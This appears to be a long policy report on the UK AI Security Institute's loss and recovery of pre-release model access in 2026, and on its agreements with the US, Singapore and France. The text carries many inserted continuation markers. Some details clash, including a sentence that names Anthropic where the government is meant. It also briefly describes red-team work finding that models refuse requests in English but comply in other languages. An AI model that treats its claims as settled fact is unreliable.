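Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the model was available only to some American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

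The reason Anthropic limited the launch to Americans is not documented, and the company declined to comment. An unnamed British government source told the Financial Times that some officials suspected an American request, but the newspaper could not confirm this. Anthropic could also have made the decision on its own to avoid a second government order, since one had forced it to withdraw its best models for weeks that summer.

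The British source also said that national security officials feared the start of a trend. Anthropic had presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for the life sciences and cybersecurity, two of AISI's main subjects. OpenAI, however, had just given AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra, and the Cabinet Office pointed to AISI's test of that model when journalists asked about Mythos 5.1.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, made a similar case in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He acknowledged that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US did. He added that AISI still saw some of the world's most capable models before release. Mint quoted his claim that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

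This is a reasonable defence of part of the institute's work. If several companies' models reach a new level of ability at about the same time, the government can learn roughly what all of them can do by testing one. But safeguards and their flaws differ from company to company, so Anthropic could not learn from a test of Astra how someone might get past the protections on Mythos 5.1.

### The White House request

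On 22 September Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, met Trump in New York. Burnham was using his visit to the United Nations to propose a leading role for AISI in AI safety and a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is responsible for cybersecurity policy at the White House. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and another person with knowledge of the matter, according to a Greek account, Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic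 to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the White House did not immediately respond.

Accounts from three people on both sides of the Atlantic make it likely that the request existed. Its wording and date are unknown, as is whether the companies had agreed to it. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request so far, but the only evidence was the launch of Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted two refusals by Anthropic within a month, while the other accounts mention only Mythos 5.1.

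The senior official said the White House wanted to review the models and take steps to secure American systems before partners received the models. Asked about the policy, the official also said, "Because they're American companies", and called it "our policy with every new frontier model".

The first reason is serious because a model that finds security flaws will find them in American networks, and each additional holder is another place from which the model or its findings could leak. A government that sees the model first can start repairing its own systems before that risk grows. The request was also narrower than some headlines suggested. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) emphasizes the order in which the two governments would see a model, and an American review followed promptly by a British one would put the UK at little disadvantage.

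The effect on British testing would depend on how long the American review takes. If a developer plans to release a model 30 days after handing it over, and the American review takes all 30, British testers would get the model on the day of release. They could still study it, but the developer could no longer fix any faults they found before the public had access. The official's claim that this was already policy for every new frontier model is hard to assess, because only weeks earlier AISI had tested Astra before its release. Either the Americans had reviewed Astra first and then let AISI test it, or the policy was newer or looser than the official implied.

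The British government did not publicly dispute the reasons. In a statement carried by Business Standard, it said that AISI was still working closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no country could deal alone with risks that "do not stop at national borders". The Cabinet Office had given the same answer about Mythos 5.1 two weeks earlier. In effect, the government was arguing that a threat to American systems is also a threat to British ones, and that two sets of testers will find more than one set would. It did not address the American point about who should patch first.

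### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. A Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), described the change as a softer line on international AI safety but gave no American explanation for it. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had told developers that they must report security incidents involving their models, so the administration was moving towards more oversight overall.

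Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, gave partial confirmation the next day. He announced that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Because he spoke on the record, this is the firmest evidence that testing of new models was under way.

Argon belongs to Google, but the White House request, as Politico reported it, went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name the other models, so his statement doesn't show that either company had handed over anything new, or that AISI had finally received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had also never confirmed a wider loss of access, so they could announce good news without describing what had gone wrong.

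Narayan said that Britain relied on another country's technology and so had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he said he was very confident, because of "the conversations we've had", that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

The two governments were also bargaining over the digital services tax during these months. The Reuters reports on the return of access do not connect the two subjects, and the timing alone does not prove a link. But Britain was asking Washington for favours over access while resisting its demands over the tax, which can't have strengthened its bargaining position.

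### Whether the memorandums offered a remedy

The 2024 memorandum could not have compelled the White House to withdraw its request. It is not legally binding, and the published summaries mention no procedure for complaints. It also deals with cooperation between the two institutes, whereas the request went from a White House office to private companies. The American centre could therefore have complied with every clause while Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States.

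The phrase "share model access" in AISI's 2024 notice comes closest to giving Britain grounds to object. If the signed text contains a similar promise, Britain could have argued that the request went against the spirit of that promise. Anthropic's permission would still have been necessary.

Under the clause on information, the American centre could have passed its own findings on Mythos 5.1 to London, as AISI had sent results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Washington in 2024. Nobody has said publicly whether it did. Those findings would have been a partial substitute at best for AISI's own testing, because AISI's private hacking challenges and jailbreaks can find faults that American tests miss.

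The technology deal would have provided a forum for complaints in the form of a ministerial working group. Under the deal, the governments intended to set up the group within six months of the deal taking effect, to guide cooperation and oversee joint projects. The AI part of the deal was still stalled in February, and Britain handled the matter through ordinary diplomatic contacts.

There is no sign that Britain invoked either memorandum. The official statements carried by IT Pro, Business Standard and The Indian Express mention neither, and Narayan referred instead to a long-standing relationship built on trust. Officials may have cited the 2024 text in private. They had little reason to do so in public, because citing a non-binding document would mainly have drawn attention to the lack of a binding agreement.

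A British law would not have filled the gap either. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister replied, according to UK Parliament records, that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. A law that made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain could put real pressure on a company that wanted British customers, but it would not have affected Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone in Britain. The US government's export controls are a much stronger tool, as it had shown in June.

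Britain must therefore rely on what it can build or offer. The minister who addressed the Lords in June cited £1.6 billion of investment in the country's own AI capabilities. *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (ARY News, 2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had already announced closer work with other "middle powers" in April. Britain can also offer the quality of its testing, so the relative strength of the two bodies matters.

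### Budgets, staff and output in late 2026

The funding figures usually given for the two bodies are easy to misread because some cover one year and others several. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a secondary source, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. The £360 million often quoted for the institute is more than five times that amount. *ΗΠΑ* also reports that the government allotted the institute £240 million in 2025, which would last between three and four years at £66 million a year. The American centre's $10 million is an annual figure.

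At an exchange rate of about $1.30 to the pound, the annual budgets are roughly $86 million for the British and $10 million for the Americans, a ratio of between eight and nine to one. This is close to the Associated Press's estimate that the American budget was about one-eighth of the British. Comparing the £360 million figure, which is not annual, with $10 million would suggest a ratio of more than 40 to one. Neither source states the financial year. The British financial year starts in April and the American one in October, so even figures for the same financial year would cover different months.

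| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million (roughly $86 million) | $10 million |
| Staff | Roughly 100 | Probably a few dozen at most, judging by the budget |
| Head | Henry de Zoete | No permanent head by November |
| Publication | Its own evaluations of leading models, with some results withheld | Had stopped publishing its research by November |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |

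Salaries for a hundred people wouldn't use up £66 million, so much of the British money must go on computing, outside research and contractors. The American estimate is based on a cost of about $200,000 a person, so $10 million would pay for 50 people and nothing else. But the centre can draw on specialists elsewhere in government, as it did when the National Security Agency and other bodies helped test o1 in 2024. Its budget therefore understates what the US government could put into a review.

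Both bodies have also moved closer to the centre of government, and people close to the president and the prime minister now handle decisions about access that institute directors might once have settled between themselves. In April AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By September the Cabinet Office was answering questions about it, and Narayan held a post there. The US centre's staff were reporting informally to the White House, and the request about British access had come from a White House office.

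The British institute publishes more, but it isn't always quick to answer to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that the House of Commons committee he chairs had asked in July for a meeting and waited almost two months for a reply. The institute had then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away.

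If the White House policy requires American testers to see each model first, the speed of their review will determine when British testers can begin. The reports of the request did not name the agency that would carry out the review. If it is the centre, a body with $10 million a year and no permanent head would determine how much time its British counterpart, which has more than eight times its budget, has to test each model before release.

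## UK and Singapore: the 2024 memorandum of cooperation

The UK and Singapore signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI safety on 6 November 2024, seven months after the UK's memorandum with the US. Singapore has no leading frontier model developer of its own, so it can't offer partners the early access to models that the US and UK argued over in 2026, but it can offer test methods, staff and knowledge of Asian languages. Neither government appears to have published the memorandum, and there is little public evidence that the two countries' institutes have done much bilateral work since.

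### What the two governments signed

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, and Peter Kyle, then British technology secretary, signed the memorandum in London, where both were speaking at a Financial Times conference. The fullest account, *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) from Teo's ministry (MDDI), lists four areas of work. The institutes are to research safer AI systems and ways to manage risk, work on international safety standards, possibly through the International Network, exchange more information, and develop "safety testing frameworks" that cover AI systems from development to everyday use.

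Under the last of these, the institutes would build tests together, but the summary does not commit them to running one on any particular model. The UK and the US had promised to run at least one such test.

The British account is shorter and in one respect more ambitious. It appeared in *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, a UK government press release about the market for AI assurance, meaning firms that check whether AI systems work as intended. According to the release, the two institutes would work towards "a shared set of policies, standards, and guidance". MDDI mentions shared standards but not shared policies, which two governments with separate laws would find much harder to share. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK institute, called the agreement a first step in a long-term ambition.

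The British government has been more open about similar documents. It published a summary note of the American memorandum and the text of another memorandum with Singapore, the *Memorandum of understanding on the Green Economy Framework* (2023). It therefore has no general rule against publishing its memorandums with Singapore, though it may have a particular reason for not publishing this one.

### Why intellectual property matters in a joint test

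MDDI adds that the memorandum "maps out pathways" to closer cooperation, including frameworks for information sharing and intellectual property rights. The British summary of the UK–US memorandum has no such item. The word "frameworks" suggests that the UK and Singapore left the rules for later, and neither has announced any since.

The parts of an AI test can have different owners. For example, if two institutes test whether an AI agent will help with fraud, one might write the tasks and the other translate them. Different people might write the simulated tools, such as a fake banking system, and the scoring instructions. In Britain, the Crown normally owns the copyright in what civil servants write, while universities have their own rules for their staff. If the institutes haven't agreed how each may use the finished test, one may later need the other's permission to change it, reuse it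 or share it with a third country.

The agent tests that the International Network ran in 2025 illustrate how complicated the rights to shared test material can get. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants in one part of the exercise took tasks from seven public datasets and added ten that Kenya had written. They reworded many of the tasks, wrote new tools for some of them and translated the material into eight languages. Singapore then ran the tests on Moonshot, its own open-source testing software, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A translation usually needs the consent of whoever owns the original, and the translator acquires rights in the new version. Open licences resolve many of these issues when the material is already public.

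They don't help with material that must stay secret, such as the UK institute's private hacking challenges. If a partner published a jointly written challenge, or passed it to a developer, both institutes would lose a working test. A framework on intellectual property would therefore have to cover who owns a test, who may publish it, and when.

Both governments also have commercial interests. Singapore's institute has a mandate to help universities and companies develop products for the market, and the British government announced the memorandum while promoting its own assurance firms. One government might want to license a joint test to a national company while the other wants to release it for free.

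An institute needs more than legal rights to use a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in the Network's joint exercises. It distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the infrastructure behind it, such as computing power, funding and access to models. Kenya designed tasks, but the paper found no record that Kenya ran any model, so it could own all its tasks and still be unable to repeat the test alone. The UK and Singapore each ran models in the part of the 2025 exercise that they led, so they are better placed and mainly need each other's permission.

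### From trade in digital services to AI safety

The two governments' cooperation on AI safety grew out of their trade agreements. They concluded a free trade agreement in 2020 and three memorandums in November 2021, on digital trade paperwork, digital identities and cyber security. In February 2022 they signed a Digital Economy Agreement, which took effect the same year. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information counts those three memorandums, and two more from June 2023, as work under the Digital Economy Agreement.

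One of the June 2023 memorandums covered emerging technologies, including AI. According to MDDI's *New UK Singapore agreements on data and emerging technologies* (2023), the governments committed to promoting business partnerships on AI, identifying trustworthy uses that others could copy, and aligning technical standards. They also planned joint research by Britain's National Health Service and Singapore's National AI Office on how AI could improve health care. The memorandum focused mostly on using and selling AI, and the published list of commitments does not mention the risks of the most advanced models.

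In November 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named Singapore among the partners of the new British body. Singapore did not designate its own institute until May 2024. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is Singapore's regulator and development agency for digital technology and media. In 2024, its *About Trust Technologies* reported discussions with the British and American institutes about joint research, best practice and training experts. Staff on both sides had therefore been talking for a while when the ministers signed the memorandum in November 2024, and MDDI describes it as capturing these "active exchanges".

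According to Thian's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*, the 2024 memorandum differs from the 2023 texts mainly in putting safety ahead of use. Thian also reports that Teo favoured agreements among smaller groups of countries because global discussions take much longer. She said "we have to move when we are able to", in the hope that others can use the results as a reference.

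### An institute inside a university

The Digital Trust Centre, part of Nanyang Technological University (NTU), became Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024 (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The centre and IMDA lead the technical work together, and IMDA also handles policy and relations with foreign institutes. British officials would therefore discuss an agreement with IMDA, a regulator, though British scientists might discuss a test with the university.

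The centre is also funded differently. Singapore AISI's *About Us* lists a grant of S$50 million (roughly US$39 million) that began in October 2022, more than a year and a half before the centre became an AI safety institute. The grant also pays for work on other "trust technologies", such as ways for companies to share data safely. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the UK institute's annual budget.

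The two institutes also focus on different risks. Much of the British work concerns what malicious users could do with a frontier model. *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026), from the UK's technology department (DSIT), stresses how quickly AI systems are getting better at complex cyber-attacks. Singapore has put more effort into applications, the products that companies build on top of a model. A bank's customer-service chatbot, for example, may tell one customer another customer's balance even if its underlying model is incapable of serious hacking. In February 2025 Singapore launched a pilot that paired specialist testing firms with companies already using such products, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

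Language is Singapore's other main interest. Developers often train and check safeguards mostly in English, and a model may comply with a request in another language that it would refuse in English. In 2026 Singapore's institute brought together participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to try to make AI applications leak data, in English and in regional languages. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages, according to a summary accompanying Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The institute also studies whether people become emotionally dependent on AI systems.

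These interests could complement each other. A jailbreak that British testers find in English would be worth trying in Malay or Tamil, and the British testers would learn from how often real products fail. But the overlap shrank three months after the signing, when the UK institute ruled out work on bias. Singapore's institute still tests for biased and culturally insensitive output. AI agents are the clearest interest the two institutes still share.

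### Singapore's agreements with the EU and Australia

Singapore made two more agreements on AI in the six weeks after it signed with the UK.

| | UK | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 6 November 2024 | 20 November 2024 | 16 December 2024 |
| Form | Memorandum of cooperation | Administrative arrangement | Memorandum of understanding |
| Who signed | Ministers | Senior officials | Ministers |
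| Work on testing | Develop testing frameworks | Assess general-purpose models; develop tools and benchmarks | Share knowledge of testing |
| Intellectual property | Frameworks planned | Not in the official summary | No provision |
| Public record | Summaries | Summary | Full text |

The arrangement with the EU is the most specific about testing. MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) lists six areas of cooperation, including joint assessment of the capabilities, limitations and risks of general-purpose AI models. The others are information exchange, tools and benchmarks, standards, research and discussion of new trends. Joseph Leong, the top civil servant at MDDI, signed the arrangement with Roberto Viola, who headed the European Commission's digital department. The EU's AI Office would do much of the work on the European side. Because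 the AI Office also enforces EU law, a joint test could in principle produce evidence against a company, and the summary does not cover what Singapore's institute would do in that case.

Like the British memorandum, the EU arrangement followed earlier digital deals. The EU and Singapore formed a digital partnership in February 2023 and concluded a digital trade agreement in July 2024.

The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation on artificial intelligence between Australia and Singapore* (2024) is much broader. It replaced a 2020 memorandum and covers commercial projects, skills and jobs as well as safety. It assigns the work to ministries and IMDA, and doesn't mention an AI safety institute in either country. The whole text is public, including the administrative paragraphs that press releases leave out, which makes it useful to outsiders.

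Under its paragraph on legal status, the memorandum creates no binding rights or obligations in domestic or international law. This also applies to third parties, so a company that objected to how the governments handled its model could not base a claim on the memorandum. The governments must settle disputes by talking, without going to any international court or tribunal.

Each government pays its own costs unless the two arrange otherwise in writing. This is simple enough for meetings and seminars. Joint testing can need a lot of computing, so each project depends on someone funding it, and a partner with a small budget may have to leave the expensive part to the other.

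Each government will protect information that the other has marked confidential and will not disclose it without written consent. Unmarked information is not covered, so an unreleased test that a researcher sends to a partner is protected only if it is marked confidential. The memorandum is also subject to each country's own laws, which might require disclosure in some cases.

Either government can leave the memorandum by giving at least six months' written notice, about the same as the 180 days in the UK–US technology deal. The two can also end it by agreement at any time. Decisions already made under it stay in place unless both governments choose otherwise, which protects unfinished projects from ending abruptly. From 16 December 2026, two years after the signing, they may jointly review whether to continue, amend or end it.

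The text has no paragraph on intellectual property, although the governments expect to co-fund research and share data. It lets them make separate arrangements for particular projects, which could cover ownership. The British memorandum probably has similar paragraphs on legal status, costs and withdrawal, since these are common in such documents, but only the signed text could confirm this.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

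The closest thing to published joint work by the two institutes is the Network's 2025 exercise on AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the UK led the part on cybersecurity, and staff from both helped write the report. But they seem to have worked mostly in parallel. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the countries that contributed to each part, and it does not include the UK in Singapore's part or Singapore among those that ran or analysed the British tests. The list may omit smaller contributions, and the two must have coordinated on the exercise as a whole.

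Singapore's institute, in its description of its work, mentions two-country tests with Japan, Canada and South Korea but none with the UK. It worked with Japan to translate safety benchmarks, and with Canada to study how consistently AI models judge other models' answers across languages. With South Korea, it gave agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks and found that an agent could finish a task correctly and still mishandle the data.

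There is little other evidence of cooperation under the memorandum. Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya Hempleman* (2025) lists a member of the UK institute's staff as a contributor to a conference in Singapore in April 2025, but she worked for the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by many countries. No joint paper by the two institutes alone, shared tool or ministerial visit under the memorandum is publicly known. No renewal is publicly known either, although the UK renewed its partnership with Canada in October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

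The institutes may well exchange information, one of the four areas, without leaving a public record. The Network may also have made a separate British–Singaporean programme seem unnecessary. Both ministers praised the Network when they signed, and an institute with a small staff would have good reason to test with nine partners at once instead of one.

Singapore has meanwhile begun to seek its own arrangements with developers. On 12 June 2026 it signed a memorandum with Microsoft on testing frontier models. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, linked this to worries about Claude Mythos Preview. On 14 October Anthropic signed a memorandum with MDDI and promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models for safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore to evaluate AI models* does not mention access to models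 before release. It reports that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is a major investor in Anthropic and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. The state will help evaluate models from a company in which it has a large financial stake, so a British partner would have reason to check favourable results itself.

If these arrangements give Singapore access to unreleased models, its institute and the UK's could each test the same model under separate agreements with the developer, as the UK and US institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The 2024 memorandum already provides for the shared test methods they would need.

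## UK and France: the 2025 agreement between two institutes

In July 2025 the UK institute (AISI) and its French counterpart, INESIA, committed to hold further technical workshops. Neither government appears to have published a signed text. France is home to Mistral AI, a well-known developer of AI models, so a French testing body could in principle help AISI get access to a developer, which Singapore can't offer, but neither government has publicly promised this.

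### The 2024 partnership with Inria

AISI's first French partner was a research institute, because France didn't yet have a government body for testing advanced AI. On 29 February 2024, a month before the UK–US memorandum, the British government announced a partnership between AISI and Inria, the French national institute for research in digital science and technology. According to the UK government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024), the two institutes would jointly support "the safe and responsible development of AI technology". UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes' collaboration* describes the aim as advancing AI safety research. The government's press release mentions no specific joint test, budget or timetable.

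The British government also claimed that the partnership brought France into a growing network for AI safety testing, and that it had already agreed similar partnerships with the US institute and Singapore. The memorandum with Singapore came more than eight months later. The government was therefore using "partnership" for arrangements that it had not yet put into a memorandum, and its partnership with Inria may have been just as informal.

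The same ministerial meeting had two other results, both separate from the safety work. In DSIT, MESR and MEAE's *Joint Declaration for cooperation over Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), the British technology department and the French research and foreign ministries set out how a joint science committee would work, with a meeting every two years. The declaration mentions neither AI safety nor the two institutes. The ministers also announced £800,000 to help British and French researchers bid together for grants, mainly from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. Universities UK's *UK-France research collaborations advance renewable energy and AI, securing major new funding* reports ten bids from the schemes that followed, including one on hydrogen that won €2 million. The schemes closed in March 2026.

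### INESIA: four agencies under one name

France then organised its own testing capacity, mostly from bodies it already had. In May 2024 Inria and LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, agreed to set up an AI evaluation programme, as LNE's *AI* (2024) describes. On 31 January 2025, less than two weeks before an AI summit in Paris, the government launched INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. It brings together four bodies:

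- **ANSSI**, the national cybersecurity agency;
- **Inria**, AISI's partner from 2024;
- **LNE**, which by its own count has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language, image and robotics systems (LNE (2025) puts its experience in the field at over 15 years);
- **PEReN**, the economy ministry's centre of expertise on digital regulation.

Two government offices direct the work: the SGDSN, the secretariat that coordinates defence and national security policy for the prime minister, and the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for business. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* says that Inria had bilateral agreements with ANSSI, LNE and PEReN for several years before INESIA's launch. The government created no new legal entity for INESIA, which is therefore closer to a standing arrangement among existing partners than to a new institute. The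 official reasoning, quoted by Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, was that support for innovation must "go hand in hand" with anticipating the technology's risks.

This structure gives a foreign partner immediate access to experienced specialists, but it has no single counterpart to AISI, which has its own director, staff and budget. A British team wanting to compare hacking tests would probably go to ANSSI, while one studying how to measure a model's abilities reliably would have more to discuss with LNE or Inria. A decision affecting all four bodies would probably have to go through the SGDSN and the DGE.

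Germany made its own agreement with France in July 2026. According to ABC Color's *Alemania y Francia acuerdan más cooperación en materia de seguridad* (2026), two German ministries and the new German AI safety institute will work with the SGDSN and the DGE "within the framework of" INESIA. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* names INESIA itself as the French partner. The two descriptions are compatible, since the French bodies cooperate under the name INESIA, and the SGDSN and the DGE direct it.

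The French institute's lack of legal personality matters little for a workshop, because its four member agencies can each send people. It would matter for a contract, which the institute can't sign in its own name. If a developer offered France an unreleased model, or AISI wanted to lend its private hacking challenges under strict conditions, the French state or one of the four agencies would have to sign. The others would then need permission to see the material.

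A developer that gave AISI confidential test results might also object to AISI passing them to French bodies that could use them in work on regulatory compliance. Inria and LNE intended the methods from their evaluation programme to help apply the EU's AI law, and PEReN's expertise is in digital regulation. Neither government appears to have explained how the institutes would handle such objections.

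### February 2025: the UK declines to sign in Paris

France hosted the next full summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park and renamed the event the AI Action Summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence and security think tank RUSI, treats the new name as an unexpected turn away from the earlier meetings' focus on frontier risks. tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą* reported that 61 countries, including China, India and Germany, endorsed a closing statement on 11 February 2025 that called for AI to be open, inclusive and ethical. The UK and the US did not sign it.

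The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. It also cited concerns about national safety, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Shortly after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised excessive regulation at the same summit, Macron argued that AI needs international rules to move forward.

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris text, but they may have had different reasons. RUSI suggests that the British refusal, together with the government's continued funding of AISI, could show a willingness to defend what the Bletchley summit had started. On that view, the British thought the text did too little about serious risks, whereas Vance was worried about too much regulation. Three days after the refusal, the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. The new name fits the British emphasis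 on national security, but it doesn't settle whether a wish to stay close to Washington also played a part.

### July 2025: three official accounts of one commitment

Macron made a state visit to Britain from 8 to 10 July 2025 and met Keir Starmer, then prime minister, for a summit in Downing Street on the last day. The British account of the safety work is one sentence in a government press release mainly about the jamming of satellite navigation, *UK and France partner on navigation systems to protect critical infrastructure*. According to it, AISI and INESIA had "committed to further technical workshops" to deepen their collaboration on frontier AI research, in support of national security. "Further" implies that they had already held some. The government presented the commitment as part of existing cooperation and left it out of its list of the three agreements "being signed".

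The French treasury used more formal language. Its bulletin on British digital policy (Direction générale du Trésor, 2025) listed the two institutes' partnership among several that the governments had "officialisés", or made official. It described three university agreements as "signés", or signed. The UK government's *UK-France Leaders Declaration* names neither institute. In it, Macron and Starmer promised to lead Europe on "safely harnessing AI" by linking supercomputers, business incubators and universities.

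Neither government appears to have published any signed agreement between AISI and INESIA, and the treasury's wording leaves open the possibility that they signed nothing. UKTN's *UK and France sign supercomputing partnership* refers to an existing "cooperative agreement" between the two institutes, but this may be a journalist's description of the same commitment. The word "agreement" overstates what is publicly known. The official accounts don't give the number, dates or subjects of the workshops, and they contain no promise of a joint test, staff exchanges or shared access to models.

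Most of the other AI announcements made during the visit had little to do with safety testing:

| British side | French side | Subject | French treasury's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | INESIA | Workshops on frontier AI research | Made official |
| University of Bristol | GENCI | Supercomputing | Made official |
| Government Digital Service | DINUM, the state's digital directorate | AI in public services | Made official |
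| University College London | Inria | Joint centre for AI research | Signed |
| Oxford and Cambridge | HEC, Institut Polytechnique de Paris and Université Paris-Saclay | Joint AI institute | Signed |
| Imperial College London | CNRS, the national research centre | Engineering and science laboratory | Signed |

The supercomputing partnership links Bristol's Isambard-AI, one of Britain's most powerful AI supercomputers, with GENCI, the French national body for high-performance computing. The British government expected the partnership to speed up scientific discovery and improve public services. Evaluators could benefit too, but the government did not reserve any capacity for them in its announcement.

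Inria's new centre with University College London is separate from its 2024 partnership with AISI. The treasury describes the centre as a way to organise the two institutions' existing AI research and does not mention government testing. The agreement that Oxford and Cambridge joined uses language a little closer to safety. Irene Tracey, Oxford's vice-chancellor, spoke of "responsible and impactful AI" and mentioned the university's ethics institute (University of Oxford, 2025). It is still an agreement between universities, which have no official role in testing models for either government.

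The two governments also justified their cooperation differently. Peter Kyle, then British technology secretary, argued that Britain should work with "natural partners" such as France because threats from hostile states were growing. According to ICT Business' *UK and France Sign Several Partnerships on AI and Supercomputing*, Macron told an audience at Imperial College that both countries were lagging behind the US and China in AI. Both men were talking about technology in general. Only the British press release justified the workshops in particular, on national security grounds.

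UKTN saw the July announcements as a turning point after a more competitive period. This probably overstates the change in the safety work, since AISI had been Inria's partner for more than a year and had apparently already met INESIA's specialists. The British also did not have to change their minds about the Paris statement, because researchers can compare test methods for a few days while their governments disagree about regulation. Signing the statement would have meant endorsing a position on how the world should govern AI, which was the part the British had found unclear.

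### What the two governments did next

The two institutes do not appear to have published an account of the workshops or a paper written by just the two of them. But British and French evaluators both took part in the International Network's 2025 tests of AI agents, which gave them another way to work together.

ARY News reported that in April 2026 Liz Kendall named "middle powers" including France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security. A new UK–France science partnership followed on 29 May, but the announcement includes no work on AI safety for either institute. According to the UK government's *Millions to benefit from Sci Tech deal between UK and France*, researchers will use AI and shared data to study women's health and infectious diseases. Britain also committed £894,000 to the partnership between Bristol and GENCI, and both governments funded exchanges for early-career researchers.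 Kendall was in Paris on 29 May for a meeting of G7 ministers, where the UK and France joined the other members in a declaration that included commitments on AI safety (G7, 2026).

The UK and France have no publicly known joint statement comparable to those each has made with Germany. Germany and the UK published a joint statement on advanced AI safety on 30 June 2026, according to the Direction générale du Trésor's *Brèves numériques* (2026), and Germany and France made their declaration less than three weeks later.

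Some experts want a closer arrangement. In June 2026 the French government's planning commission brought together specialists from both countries, mostly from think tanks. The resulting paper in *Franco-British Strategic Dialogue* (Beaune, Bertoncini and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the governments combine computing power, model evaluation and access to data in one initiative, and "explore a shared European role" for AISI alongside French and European safety bodies. It also suggests AI safety as one possible subject on which the two countries could prove that cooperation works before they build anything larger. These are recommendations, and some contributors took part in a personal capacity. A shared European role would make the problem of confidential results larger, because the EU's AI Office is a regulator.

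On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered governments and companies for a meeting that ended with another French text on AI, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. This is much closer to AISI's work than the February 2025 statement was. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that the French communiqué set no timetable or penalties.

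Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the meeting remotely and offered AISI's expertise. He also planned to put AI at the forefront of the G20 when Britain chairs it in 2027. But the UK was not among the first six signatory countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), according to a Canadian government list in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). The call remained open to new signatories, and the accounts of the meeting include no British explanation for not signing at first.

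## The 2026 agreements among middle powers

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, announced that the UK would work more closely on AI with other "so-called middle power nations". By mid-November the UK had made agreements on AI safety with Australia, Germany and Norway and renewed its 2024 partnership with Canada. Canada had also made an agreement with South Korea. Few leading AI developers are based in these six countries, and the best known of them, Google DeepMind in London, has an American owner.

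### What Kendall meant by "middle powers"

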